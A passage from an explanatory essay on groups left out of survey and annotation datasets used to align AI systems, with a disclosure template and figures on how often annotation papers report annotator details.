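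A range is awkward for a developer because a reward model needs a single number. The developer can check whether the decision would be the same at both ends of the range. In the example with blunt and gentle replies, suppose the invented group's views are unknown. With population weights, support for gentle replies is between 50.4% and 51.4%, so gentle wins whatever the group thinks (ignoring sampling error). With equal group weights, support is between 32.7% and 66.0%, so the developer can't know which wins without asking the group.

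### Speaking for people without asking them

When someone has to publish a total, leaving a group out amounts to giving it the average view of the other groups, so a careful prediction can be an improvement. For example, suppose 80% of the missing group holds a view, but leaving the group out implies 50%. A model that includes religious attendance might predict 70%, which is closer to the true figure.

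But a prediction can do more harm than a gap if it is presented as the group's own opinion. Members never had a chance to object to it, and a company could cite the prediction as evidence that it had considered their views. The prediction could also remove the incentive to recruit them, because the table would look complete. Wu and colleagues write that their method's results should not replace surveys or consultation with the communities concerned.

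The better compromise is to allow predictions more readily in the total than in the group's own figure. If a group is 1% of the population, an error in its prediction can change the total by at most one percentage point, and the dataset's makers can label the prediction as such. In the group's own line, they should state that nobody from the group answered and leave the percentage blank, unless the earlier rules on tested methods and refusals allow a prediction.

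This compromise works less well when the missing group is large. If two-thirds of a country is offline, a predicted total depends mostly on guesses about people nobody asked. The dataset's makers should then publish a figure for people online and label it as covering only them.

### A reporting template

Readers can judge these choices only if the makers publish them. The template below follows the invented group through the survey of 2,000.

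| Field | Entry for the invented group | Rule responsible or source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 1% | Census or other outside count |
| Expected in a sample of 2,000 | 20 | Population share × sample size |
| Lost because the survey could not reach them | 10 | Online recruitment only |
| Lost because of language | 5 | No questionnaire in a language they read |
| Lost to refusals and quality checks | 0 | Fieldwork records |
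| Lost because the group was too small | 5 | Minimum of 30 respondents |
| Counted | 0 | Final data file |
| Method for the group's own figure | None, figure withheld | No answers left after the minimum |
| Share of that figure owed to the group's own answers | 0% | No answers used |
| Treatment in the national total | Average view of everyone else | Group dropped, other weights rescaled |
| Range of the total if the group held any view | 49.5% to 50.5% | Worst-case limits |

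The entry shows which cause of missing data to address first. Removing the minimum sample size would recover five respondents at no cost, but their answers would hardly affect the shrinkage estimate. Translating the questionnaire would raise the number to about 10, and also reaching people offline in their own language would raise it to about 20. A reader who saw only "insufficient data" might blame the minimum for the whole loss.

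Some entries are estimates because nobody can count the people a survey never reached. For these, the makers have to use outside figures on internet access and languages, and say so. The number removed by a minimum is an exact count, though they may have to print it as "fewer than 10" to protect privacy. It also helps to list groups of unknown size, with "unknown" as their population share, because a table based only on census categories leaves out anyone the census doesn't identify.

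### What dataset documentation discloses now

Current documentation provides only part of this information. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,603 papers from major language-technology conferences between 2018 and 2025. These papers describe 2,667 tasks in which people labelled, rated or wrote text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the details. On 41 papers, it agreed with the researchers' final answers 80% of the time, while individual human readers agreed with one another 79% of the time.

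| Detail | Tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited people | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Published guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Of these, language proficiency is the most relevant to who is missing, and papers leave it out for about three-quarters of the tasks. Reporting is also worse when people judge a model's output than when they help build a dataset. Reporting improved over the years, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain when the conferences introduced a checklist for responsible research in 2022. They searched for papers that mention human annotation prominently, so the true reporting rates are probably lower.

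Demographic reporting is also poor in hate-speech datasets, where annotators' backgrounds clearly matter. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) reports that 78 of the datasets it surveyed, more than half, give no demographic information about annotators. Only 33 give annotators' age, and 33 give their gender. Nine datasets discard items on which annotators disagreed, which can remove a minority's objections even when its members took part in the annotation.

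Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' age, gender, country and political orientation for subjective tasks. That would describe who took part, but readers would still have to work out who did not. The paper's 26 categories include whether researchers screened crowdworkers or filtered out bad answers, but not how many people each rule removed, which groups those people belonged to, or which population the data should represent. Tomar goes further for fairness audits and proposes nine items to disclose, such as the normal variation between repeated runs. However, Tomar's own analysis drops groups with fewer than 25 records.

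Researchers who build the better datasets of human values already have much of the information required to fill in the template. But readers have to do arithmetic to find out who is missing from Community Alignment's balanced subset, or that the Singapore study dropped every Eurasian respondent. In both cases, the researchers could have reported the omission by adding a line to a table.
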